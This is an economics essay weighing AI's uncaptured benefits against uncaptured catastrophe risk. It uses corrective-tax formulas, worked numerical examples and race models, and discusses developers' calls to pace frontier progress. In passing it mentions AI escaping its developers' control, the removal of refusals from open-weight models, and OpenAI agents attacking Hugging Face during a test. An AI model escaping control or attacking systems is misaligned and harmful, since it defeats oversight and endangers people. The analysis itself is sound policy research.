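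Distillation carries value from one developer to another more directly. A company sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It pays the ordinary price of using the model, which can be far less than the rival spent learning how to produce those answers. This resembles studying a competitor's memory chip, as described in the previous section, except that the company can also put questions to the model. The rival can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but it then has to identify the copier among its ordinary customers.

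Leading developers have raised their revenue despite all this. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the most advanced models are also quickly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

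So competitors soon match each new capability, and developers earn their money by replacing it with a better one. That gives developers a strong reason to do research even if they keep little of the value of any single result. Business stealing adds to the incentive, because a developer that is a few months ahead takes sales from competitors' nearly identical products.

### What heavy spending proves

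AI developers appear to be investing too much, although one would expect them to invest too little if they keep so little of AI's value. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Data centres are the main reason this spending is rising, although some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. In the third quarter, it was 84 percent higher than a year before. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a forecast that capital spending will use up almost all the cash that the largest cloud companies' businesses generate. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

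These sums show that uncaptured benefits haven't left AI short of money, but they don't show that investment is too high. Whether it is too high depends on what the next project would add. Like the oven manufacturer, a developer will drop a project that would earn it less than the research costs, however much everyone else would gain. This can happen whether the developer has already spent $1 billion that year or $100 billion.

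Most of the capital spending isn't research. Two companies can't use the same chip at the same moment, so the owner of a data centre can charge whoever uses it. But an idea for training models more efficiently can help every developer at once, and its inventor has trouble charging any of them. The industry could therefore buy the right number of chips, or even too many, and still do too little research.

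Operating losses are ambiguous too, because investors may accept them in the expectation of large profits later, and they may be wrong. If a data centre lasts five years and its owners need a return of 10 percent, $730 billion of spending has to bring in about $193 billion a year. That is slightly more than the estimated total gain to American consumers from generative AI, although the data centres also serve businesses and other countries. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales had not grown in two months and were nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

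Investors can lose money on something that is good for everyone else. Critics of AI spending often compare it to the spending of telecommunications companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable and went bankrupt, leaving behind a technology that people still use. Such investors unintentionally pay the subsidy that economists would recommend for an activity with large spillovers. This matters more for the netting argument than whether the investors do well. If their optimism already makes up for the benefits that developers can't capture, the inability to capture them no longer holds development back, which leaves less to set against the uncaptured risk.

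Economic models of AI can include this kind of underinvestment. Epoch AI's GATE model, which projects how spending on computing power and research could automate the economy, does so with an "R&D wedge", the gap between the return on research to society and the return its funder takes into account. If the funder counts only 40 cents of each dollar of benefit, it stops funding research when the next dollar spent would still produce $2.50 of benefits. A larger wedge means less research, so chips and software improve more slowly and automation arrives later. With no wedge, the modelled economy does all the research that is worth its cost to society, which real developers have no reason to do. The wedge covers only benefits. A model would need a second wedge, with the opposite effect, for expected losses that developers do not bear.

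### Dangerous capabilities spread the same way

Falling prices, open weights and distillation make AI more accessible for both good and bad uses. If the price of an expert-level answer drops 725-fold, it drops for fraudsters as well as students. A model that can help a hospital's technicians find a security flaw can also help someone attack the hospital.

Copying can even spread a capability more easily than it spreads the safeguards around it. A developer that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests, block a user, or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public it can do none of these things, and people who download them can retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse. A company that distils a rival's model may copy its skill at chemistry without taking over its rules about which chemistry questions to answer. (Openness may have a compensating advantage, since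 in one model of competition full publication slows a race between developers.)

Copying therefore changes both sides of the netting calculation. It lowers *s*, the original developer's share of the benefit. It also tends to lower *r*, the developer's share of the loss, because victims of an attack with a copied model may have trouble tracing the attack to the original developer and even more trouble collecting damages. It can also raise *p*, because more people can cause a catastrophe. A calculation that counts the free use of copied models as a benefit to others must also count their misuse as a loss.

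The delay before a capability spreads affects its benefits and risks differently. If a free version arrives a year after the original, most users lose only a year of cheaper access. But software companies get a year to find and repair the flaws that the new model can detect before every attacker has the same tool.

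## When the two externalities cancel in a single decision

Whether a developer's next step leaves everyone else better or worse off depends on how far the developer has already gone. Early steps may bring large benefits at little risk, but as development continues, the benefits of each step may become small and the risk much greater. The two externalities can therefore cancel at one level of development and differ greatly at every other.

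### A tax that can turn into a subsidy

Let *x* be the amount of development a company does, measured for example by its spending on research. *B* and *p* earlier stood for the effects of a single step, but here *B*(*x*) is the total benefit to everyone and *p*(*x*) is the total probability of catastrophe. The company pays the full cost of the work, *c*(*x*). As before, it gets a share *s* of the benefit and bears a share *r* of the loss *L*. Because the cost is counted separately here, *s* is the company's share before it pays for its research.

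The company's own payoff is

*sB*(*x*) − *rp*(*x*)*L* − *c*(*x*),

and the payoff to society as a whole is

*B*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)*L* − *c*(*x*).

The company keeps going until one more unit of development adds nothing to the first expression. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses, would keep going until one more unit adds nothing to the second. Write *B*′(*x*) and *p*′(*x*) for what one more unit adds to the benefit and to the probability of catastrophe. The corrective tax on that unit is the difference between what it adds for the company and what it adds for society:

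*t* = (1 − *r*)*p*′(*x*)*L* − (1 − *s*)*B*′(*x*).

The cost drops out because the company already pays it, so *t* equals the expected loss that the unit imposes on other people minus the benefit it brings them. The externalities cancel only where *t* is zero. If *t* is negative, the government should pay the company instead of charging it.

Suppose a company can take five steps, each with a smaller benefit and a greater risk than the one before. Extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, and the company collects 10 percent of the benefits and bears almost none of the loss. (All dollar amounts in the table are in trillions.)

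| Step | Added benefit | Added risk | Expected loss | Corrective tax | Society's total gain so far, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.05% | 4 | −86 | 96 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.1% | 8 | −37 | 138 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% | 16 | −2 | 142 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.4% | 32 | 23 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8% | 64 | 59.5 | 61 |

If no step costs the company more than a few hundred billion dollars, it will take all five. The world will then be $61 trillion better off than if the company had done nothing, but $81 trillion worse off than if it had stopped after step three, where the two externalities nearly cancel. Over all five steps, people outside the company gain $42.5 trillion. Someone who looked only at that total might recommend a subsidy, even though the last two steps should be taxed heavily.

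The opposite mistake is to tax the harm and ignore the benefit. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) would base a corrective tax on marginal harm, and they include catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies leave out of their decisions. They note that externalities can also be beneficial, but they use the word only for harms. In the example, a tax on harm alone would be $16 trillion at step three, but the company would collect only $2 trillion from that step, so it would stop too early. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly measured tax can discourage useful activity, and they consider the probability and size of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative.

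### What a $100 billion project can justify

Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each puts the loss from extinction at $8 quadrillion. In expectation, each percentage point of extinction risk therefore costs $80 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance costs $8 billion. The $1 million figure is deliberately low. At the American figure of $10 million used for Weil's bet, every break-even risk below would be about a tenth as large.

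If a project is worth $100 billion and its developer collects 10 percent, other people get $90 billion. Dividing that by the $8 quadrillion external cost of extinction gives 0.0011 percent, so the net externality turns negative once the project adds more than about a 1 in 89,000 chance of extinction.

A project with a negative net externality may still be worth doing. Suppose the research costs $2 billion and the project adds a risk of 1 in 85,000. The expected loss is $94.1 billion, so other people lose $4.1 billion on balance. But the developer makes a profit of $8 billion, so society as a whole gains $3.9 billion. The developer would rightly go ahead even if it had to pay a tax of $4.1 billion.

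The reverse can happen too. Suppose the research costs $20 billion and the risk is 1 in 90,000. Other people now gain $1.1 billion on balance, but the developer loses $10 billion, so the project makes society poorer. A subsidy of $1.1 billion would not persuade the developer to go ahead, which is the right result. The sign of the net externality determines whether the government should charge or pay the developer, but whether the project should happen also depends on the developer's profit.

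The threshold of 1 in 89,000 covers only the project's own effects. If the project also helped other companies build more powerful systems, the calculation should include the benefits and risks of those systems. It should also include catastrophes short of extinction. At $1 million a life, a pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity would cost $80 trillion, and it might be much more likely than one that killed everybody. Faivre and Cen add that even the possibility of catastrophe does harm, because people live in fear of it and spend money preparing for it.

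### Having AI and having it a year sooner

Advanced AI as a whole could justify a much larger risk than one project. Suppose it raised the world's income by $12 trillion a year forever, which is roughly a tenth of what the world now produces. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that gain is worth 12/0.03, or $400 trillion, and would balance an extinction risk of 5 percent. (The figure is closer to 4.8 percent if one also allows for the fact that an extinct humanity would not receive the $400 trillion.)

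But a developer rarely chooses between having advanced AI and never having it. If the same AI would otherwise arrive a year later, the developer's haste gives the world one extra year of benefits, worth about $12 trillion, which balances a catastrophic risk of only 0.15 percent. Even ten extra years would be worth about $102 trillion and balance a risk of 1.3 percent.

Suppose the fast route to advanced AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, for an expected loss of $80 trillion. Compared with never building advanced AI, the fast route would do five times as much good as harm. But it would do almost seven times as much harm as good compared with building the same AI a year later with no risk. So one can believe both that AI is well worth its risks and that developers should spend another year making it safer.

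The $400 trillion figure depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1 percent, it would be $1,200 trillion, enough to balance a 15 percent risk. The figure also includes the income of people born centuries from now, while the $8 quadrillion counts only the lives of people alive today. Omitting future lives matters because extinction, unlike a war or a recession, leaves nobody to recover. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) draws this contrast.

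The $12 trillion excludes deaths that earlier medical advances would prevent. In the comments under Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Barnett suggested that a one-year pause should have to reduce the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points, because about 0.7 percent of people die each year. Both dollar figures also give a dollar the same value for rich and poor people, which affects the estimated value of a richer world.

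The gain also depends on how soon customers would receive it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) values AI's benefit in the way this calculation requires, as what finishing a month earlier would add to customers' services. In Gan's example, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. When it reaches its final model, it no longer needs the 50 percent used for capabilities research. If those chips can serve customers immediately, the customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so customers lose a great deal with each month of delay. If the chips are unsuitable for that work, customers lose only a month's use of a better model.

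### How much risk haste adds

These comparisons should also count only the part of the risk that depends on the decision. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction still has to estimate how much of that risk developers would remove by taking another year. In the same comment thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. Barnett replied that he put the total risk at not much higher than 10 percent, so it would be hard for any policy to achieve that much. He was also sceptical of the ways a pause was supposed to help.

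At $80 trillion a point, Kokotajlo's guess makes the pause worth at least $800 trillion, against a cost of $12 trillion. But Barnett could think that guess far too high and still favour the pause on these numbers, since a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough, or 0.7 points by his own standard.

The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows a more detailed calculation. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

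In the model, each month that a company has a powerful AI system in use carries some risk, and so does each increase in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. Safety research reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower development therefore gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means more months of risk from existing systems.

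Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month". At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Because the chance of getting through safely starts at only 25 percent, this raises it by about 2.1 percentage points. At $80 trillion a point, the month is worth about $166 trillion in avoided losses, while it delays only $1 trillion of benefits.

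Those results depend on a very high starting risk. If the hazard is smaller at every stage by the same proportion, a month of delay is worth less, and its costs and benefits balance when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is about 0.2 percent. Above that level, the world gains from going at least a little slower than full speed. (Gan does not make this comparison. The model counts what the companies themselves stand to win or lose, and leaves out customers' gains and everyone else's losses.)

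Delay can also increase the risk. Suppose increases in capability are harmless, and all the danger comes from having powerful systems in use until the last stage, after which Gan assumes the danger is over. Each month of delay then only prolongs the exposure. *p*′(*x*) is therefore negative, so faster development brings other people both more benefit and less risk, and the government should subsidise it. This position is coherent, but it rejects premise 3 of the netting argument.

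### Developers would die too

We can use the formula to quantify Barnett's objection to premise 2, which is that developers share the risk. If a company has 10,000 staff and investors and every life counts equally, *r* is about 0.0001 percent. *r* stays small even if we include the loss of the company itself, because $1.5 trillion, investors' valuation of Anthropic, is only 0.02 percent of $8 quadrillion. Including 100 million people who own some of the company's shares through pension funds would raise *r* to a little over 1 percent, but few managers think about those people's survival when they decide whether to release a product.

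Sharing the risk would not stop developers from deploying too early, even if each bore half of the total loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who would both be ruined if either one's system failed. Each fully counts its own ruin, *D*, but ignores its rival's, so it counts only half of the total loss of 2*D* and deploys earlier than a social planner would. In that model *r* is one half, several hundred thousand times its value for the company with 10,000 people.

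Developers who would bear only a small part of the world's loss may still fear dying, so their behaviour depends on how their own possible loss compares with their own possible gain. Suppose the research is already paid for and the 10,000 people share the $10 billion from the project above equally, so that each stands to gain $1 million. Someone who values their own life at $10 million would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, so for $1 million they would accept a risk of up to 10 percent. The table shows how that limit changes if they value their lives more highly or also care about other people.

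| What the 10,000 people take into account | Highest extinction risk they would accept |
|---|---|
| Their profit, and their own lives at $10 million each | 1 in 10 |
| Their profit, and their own lives at $100 million each | 1 in 100 |
| Their profit, and their own lives at $1 billion each | 1 in 1,000 |
| As in the first row, plus 1 cent for every dollar that others gain or lose | 1 in 7,300 |
| As in the first row, plus 10 cents for every dollar that others gain or lose | 1 in 42,000 |
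| Everyone's gains and losses equally | 1 in 80,000 |

Other people would want the developers to stop at a risk of 1 in 89,000. Self-preservation alone would make them stop there only if each of the 10,000 valued their own life at $89 billion. The first row probably overstates their recklessness, since people usually demand disproportionately more money to accept a large risk of death than a small one. But someone who drives to work would hardly worry about a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is almost nine times what the rest of the world should accept for this project.

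A self-interested developer who would gain *W* by winning and lose *D* in a catastrophe should find the gamble attractive only when the probability of catastrophe is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, uses this threshold to argue that developers could agree to hold back. For someone who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 percent. If they believe those estimates and value their lives that highly compared with success, fear for themselves should be enough to make them prefer that nobody take the gamble.

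Self-interest can also favour haste. A commenter on the post observed that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligent AI quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A developer who believes this has far more than money to gain. AI Impacts also points out that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, so a 65-year-old executive may expect to enjoy all of the profit while facing little of the danger.

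Concern for other people makes a larger difference in the table than fear of death does. If the 10,000 care about strangers only one hundredth as much as about themselves, the risk they would accept falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 7,300, because the loss to strangers is so large. But this assumes their concern grows in proportion to the number of people at risk. Someone who cared about an $8 quadrillion loss to strangers at one cent on the dollar would give up $80 billion to prevent a 0.1 percent chance of it, and hardly anyone cares that much about strangers. Grace's imaginary employee, who would not give up a career to reduce the risk to humanity by 1 percent, seems more realistic. Grace also describes a client who believes AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humanity, but still hires one for $100 because a human lawyer would cost $10,000.

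Some developers have a legal reason to consider people other than their stockholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. These arrangements may well make the company more careful, although the directors still decide how much weight each interest gets. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without government intervention, and finds that slowing down is easier for companies that take any account of losses to society.

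If a developer gives a weight *w* to every dollar that other people gain or lose, the corrective tax becomes (1 − *w*)*t*. The tax shrinks but keeps its sign, because a developer who cares about strangers' deaths presumably also cares about their cures and higher incomes. An altruistic developer will therefore be more cautious than a selfish one if they think the risk is above the break-even point, but will want to go faster if they think it is below. In the latter case they may, like Andreessen, consider going faster a moral obligation.

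## How competition between developers changes the balance

The analysis so far has assumed a developer with no rivals. A company with rivals has another reason to hurry, because whoever finishes first may take most of the market. This can make developers move too fast even when they keep very little of the value they create.

### Patent races

The economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) modelled companies competing to make the same invention. A company deciding whether to join such a race considers its own chance of winning. But if others are already racing, one of them will probably make the invention anyway, so the newcomer mostly makes it arrive a little sooner.

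Suppose an invention would benefit the world by $1 billion a year forever, which is worth $20 billion at a discount rate of 5 percent. The first company to make it collects $1 billion in total, or 5 percent of that value. Each company pays $50 million to enter the race and would take two years on average to make the invention alone.

| Company to enter | Average wait for the invention | What the newcomer expects to earn | What its entry adds for everyone |
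|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | $909 million | $18.2 billion |
| 2nd | 12 months | $476 million | $866 million |
| 3rd | 8 months | $323 million | $307 million |
| 6th | 4 months | $164 million | $64 million |
| 7th | 3.4 months | $141 million | $46 million |
| 19th | 1.3 months | $52 million | $6 million |

The first two companies to enter add more value to the world than they gain themselves, but each later entrant gains more than it adds, because most of what it expects to win would otherwise have gone to a rival. Nineteen companies will enter, although six would be best for the world. These companies spend three times as much on research as would be best for the world, even though 95 percent of the value they create goes to others.

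The example is exaggerated, because all nineteen want exactly the same thing and learn nothing from one another. Among American companies in general, spillovers outweigh business stealing, but a few AI developers racing for one market may be an exception.

In the formula for the corrective tax, a race adds a third term. If one more unit of development takes an amount *m* from rivals, the tax on it becomes

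*t* = (1 − *r*)*p*′(*x*)*L* − (1 − *s*)*B*′(*x*) + *m*.

In the five-step example, the right policy for the third step was a subsidy of $2 trillion. If that step also won the company $3 trillion of its rivals' business, the right policy would be a tax of $1 trillion. A subsidy is therefore justified only if the benefits to others exceed the rivals' losses plus the expected harm from catastrophe.

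### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much a race might speed up the most dangerous period of AI development. In his model, which the previous section used to value a month of delay, each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys them all. If they survive, one wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and the other two keep only their ordinary business. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning from a third to 55 percent.

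If all three companies delay by a month, they lose 0.25 percent of their combined value because they receive the same money a month later. A company that delays alone also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. Because it owns only a third of what the industry would lose in a catastrophe, it counts only a third of the danger that its delay removes. It will therefore wait only if a month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or 0.0825, while the industry as a whole would wait for a reduction of 0.0025.

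The table shows what happens when Gan removes the prize for speed, the uncounted risk, or both. A common rule, which sets the same research share for all three companies, removes both.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts the whole industry's risk, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
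| Speed does not help win the prize, but each company counts only its own risk | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. It ends the contest for the prize and makes companies count the whole industry's risk, and the share of the reduction due to each change depends on which comes first. Ending the contest accounts for 63 points (91 percent) if it comes first, but only 27 points (39 percent) if companies already count the whole industry's risk. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance at the prize.

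These numbers are still illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's scenario, and so is the number of companies. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. He did not observe how much a head start is worth. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it by only 21 points, and the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. The result also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing from it, even companies under a common rule would not slow down.

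The common rule is the best one for the three companies, but it may not be the best for the world. The netting argument is about customers' gains and outsiders' losses. The model leaves out both, so Gan's figure of 69 months cannot show whether the argument is right.

The valuations in the previous section suggest that the uncaptured risk matters more than the uncaptured benefits. Under the common rule, the companies stop slowing down when another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by only 0.0025. That month would still raise the world's chance of survival by about 0.24 percentage points, worth $19 trillion at $80 trillion a point, and would delay about $1 trillion of benefits. A social planner would therefore go more slowly still. The common rule would be too slow only if a month's delay cost other people more than $19 trillion, nearly twice what the world now produces in a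 month. But if the danger is below the earlier break-even level of about 0.2 percent, a race pushes companies in the right direction.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that the race would also end if every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because nobody could then get ahead and win the prize by moving faster.

Publishing research findings also changes how each company weighs the risk. When findings are secret, a company that does more research keeps all the time it saves, while its rivals share the added danger. Publication lets the rivals share the saved time too, so each company faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry and chooses the same pace as under the common rule.

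This is the extreme case of the spillovers described earlier. An inventor whose ideas reach everyone at once has little reason to hurry. That is usually an argument for subsidising research, but here the weaker incentive slows a race that was too fast.

Publishing research would do less in practice. Gan points out that a delay before release gives the publisher a head start, that companies could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. He treats the danger mainly as AI that escapes its developers' control, but publication could also make misuse more likely, as open weights do.

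### Racing at a loss

More competitors make the race worse in Gan's model. With two companies, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. Each additional company in that model brings its own computing power, so one might suspect that the extra resources cause the extra risk. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and still find that dividing them among more companies increases the danger, because each spends more of its share on speed and less on safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

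They also find a critical market size below which each company expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the companies expect to lose but race anyway. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose the winner of a race gets $400 billion unless there is a catastrophe, which would cost each company's owners and staff $2 trillion. With two equally matched companies and a 4 percent risk, each expects to gain $112 billion. With four companies and a 10 percent risk, each expects to lose $110 billion. But if one drops out and the risk falls only to 9 percent, that company expects to lose $180 billion, because it still faces most of the danger and has no chance at the prize. So each company prefers to stay in the race, even though all four would prefer that nobody raced.

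Limiting resources could backfire when there are few competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the field is below the critical size, companies with more resources develop AGI sooner but also more safely, because they have more to spend on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that a small subsidy for one competitor's computing power can make a race more dangerous, but a very large one can make it safer, since a company sure to win can spend its remaining resources on safety.

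### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

In Tan's model of two rival developers who would both be harmed by a catastrophe, the risk of one does not make them both stop, however severe it would be.

Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of working, which would earn its developer $10 trillion, and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost the developer and its rival $20 trillion each. Deploying the system costs $1 trillion. A developer that deploys it expects to lose $6 trillion. If the developer waits and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, it expects to lose $10 trillion, so it is $4 trillion better off deploying first.

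Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the two losses to $16 trillion and $20 trillion, so going first is still $4 trillion better. The catastrophe costs the same in both cases and drops out of the comparison. With a chance *q* that the system is safe, a prize *V* and a deployment cost *I*, the advantage of going first is

*qV* − *I*.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which rivals deploy even though they expect a loss. A larger catastrophe widens this range because it lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making waiting the better option.

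Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes its own system has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50 percent chance. Going first is then worth $5.5 trillion, or $6.5 trillion if the catastrophe is twice as bad. Tan sees this reasoning in Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all given safety as a reason to build advanced AI themselves.

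The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If the rival would also wait, neither faces the catastrophe, and its size matters again. Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect peace. He also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals who have not yet started racing can agree to hold back, provided they would lose more from the catastrophe than they would gain by being first. In Gan's summary of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high risk rules out perpetual racing.

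Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser instead got 40 percent of the $10 trillion, the advantage of going first in the example would disappear. AI developers today usually match one another's new capabilities within months, which suggests that coming second is still worthwhile. That could change if a small lead allowed a company to build much better AI before anyone else caught up.

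### Would developers ask to be slowed down?

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) suggests that everyone might privately consider the race madness while nobody wants to be the one to urge caution. Barnett disagreed in the comments. He again argued that developers share the risk, and added that the benefits of AI are widely shared too, so each company's interests already include much of society's. He thinks companies develop AI at different speeds because they disagree about the facts, such as how quickly risk grows with capability.

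Barnett would be right about the balance of benefit and risk if developers bore the same share of the losses as they collected of the benefits. A company with 1 percent of each would weigh them against each other as the world does. But a company that collects 10 percent of the benefits and bears 0.02 percent of the losses gives the benefits 500 times too much relative weight. Being first also brings a company a private benefit with no matching benefit to society.

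Barnett later accepted that a slight lead can decide whether a company goes bankrupt or makes enormous profits, and that this gives companies a reason to take more risk. He doubts that the effect is strong enough to make the best pace for society much slower than the actual one. He also thinks that some forces slow development too much. For example, a politician who restricts AI gets the credit at home, while the delay harms people all over the world.

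Barnett proposed a test. If companies wanted a collective slowdown but felt unable to slow down alone, they would lobby for rules that bound everyone and meanwhile go as fast as they could. As far as he knew, none of them was doing this.

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.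 Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

The first agreement that followed was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29. It is a voluntary promise to introduce safety controls and audits, and it does not limit speed. Gan calculates that even if such measures raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, racing companies would respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

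On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and related work.

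Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days. This difference is close to what Barnett's test requires, since the company is willing to accept a wait at least four times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

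But Anthropic did slow down on its own, which a company in a desperate race would not do. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, if the delay set one of three equal companies back by the full six weeks, that company's chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33 to 31 percent.

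Acting alone also has limited benefit. If one company in the model adopted the very slow pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would respond to a believable commitment by slowing down.

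Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Carl Shulman, commenting on Sharpe's post, argued that an American slowdown without an international agreement would use up that lead and leave less time for safety later, when it would matter most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure or because it had been copying American models.

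Amodei's essays also give Barnett's explanation some support. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He now wants slower development, though he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". But he also asked for rules that would bind his competitors, which a disagreement about the facts alone would not explain.

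A company may have selfish reasons to ask for such rules. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and the leading company may like a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's own strategy encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field but thinks it can also pressure competitors to adopt safer practices.

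Even companies that did not fear a catastrophe might want a collective slowdown. Each new model quickly makes the previous one less valuable, so if all companies released models less often, each company could charge a high price for longer and spend less on research. Customers would be worse off because progress would be slower. Barnett's test can therefore show that a collective slowdown would benefit AI companies, but not that it would benefit everyone else.

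## How models weigh AI's gains against extinction risk

Whether everyone else would gain from slower AI development depends on how AI's benefits compare with its danger. Several economists have asked how large a chance of extinction a social planner would accept for those benefits. Their answers range from almost none to more than 90 percent, mainly because they disagree about what extra wealth and extra years of life are worth. The range has little to do with how dangerous AI is, because the models take the danger as given.

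### What lives and dollars are worth

Economists who price risk usually start from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, the figure that US regulators use. It describes how people trade money against small risks, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

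In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) converts this figure into a value for each year of life. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) Someone aged 40 may have 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

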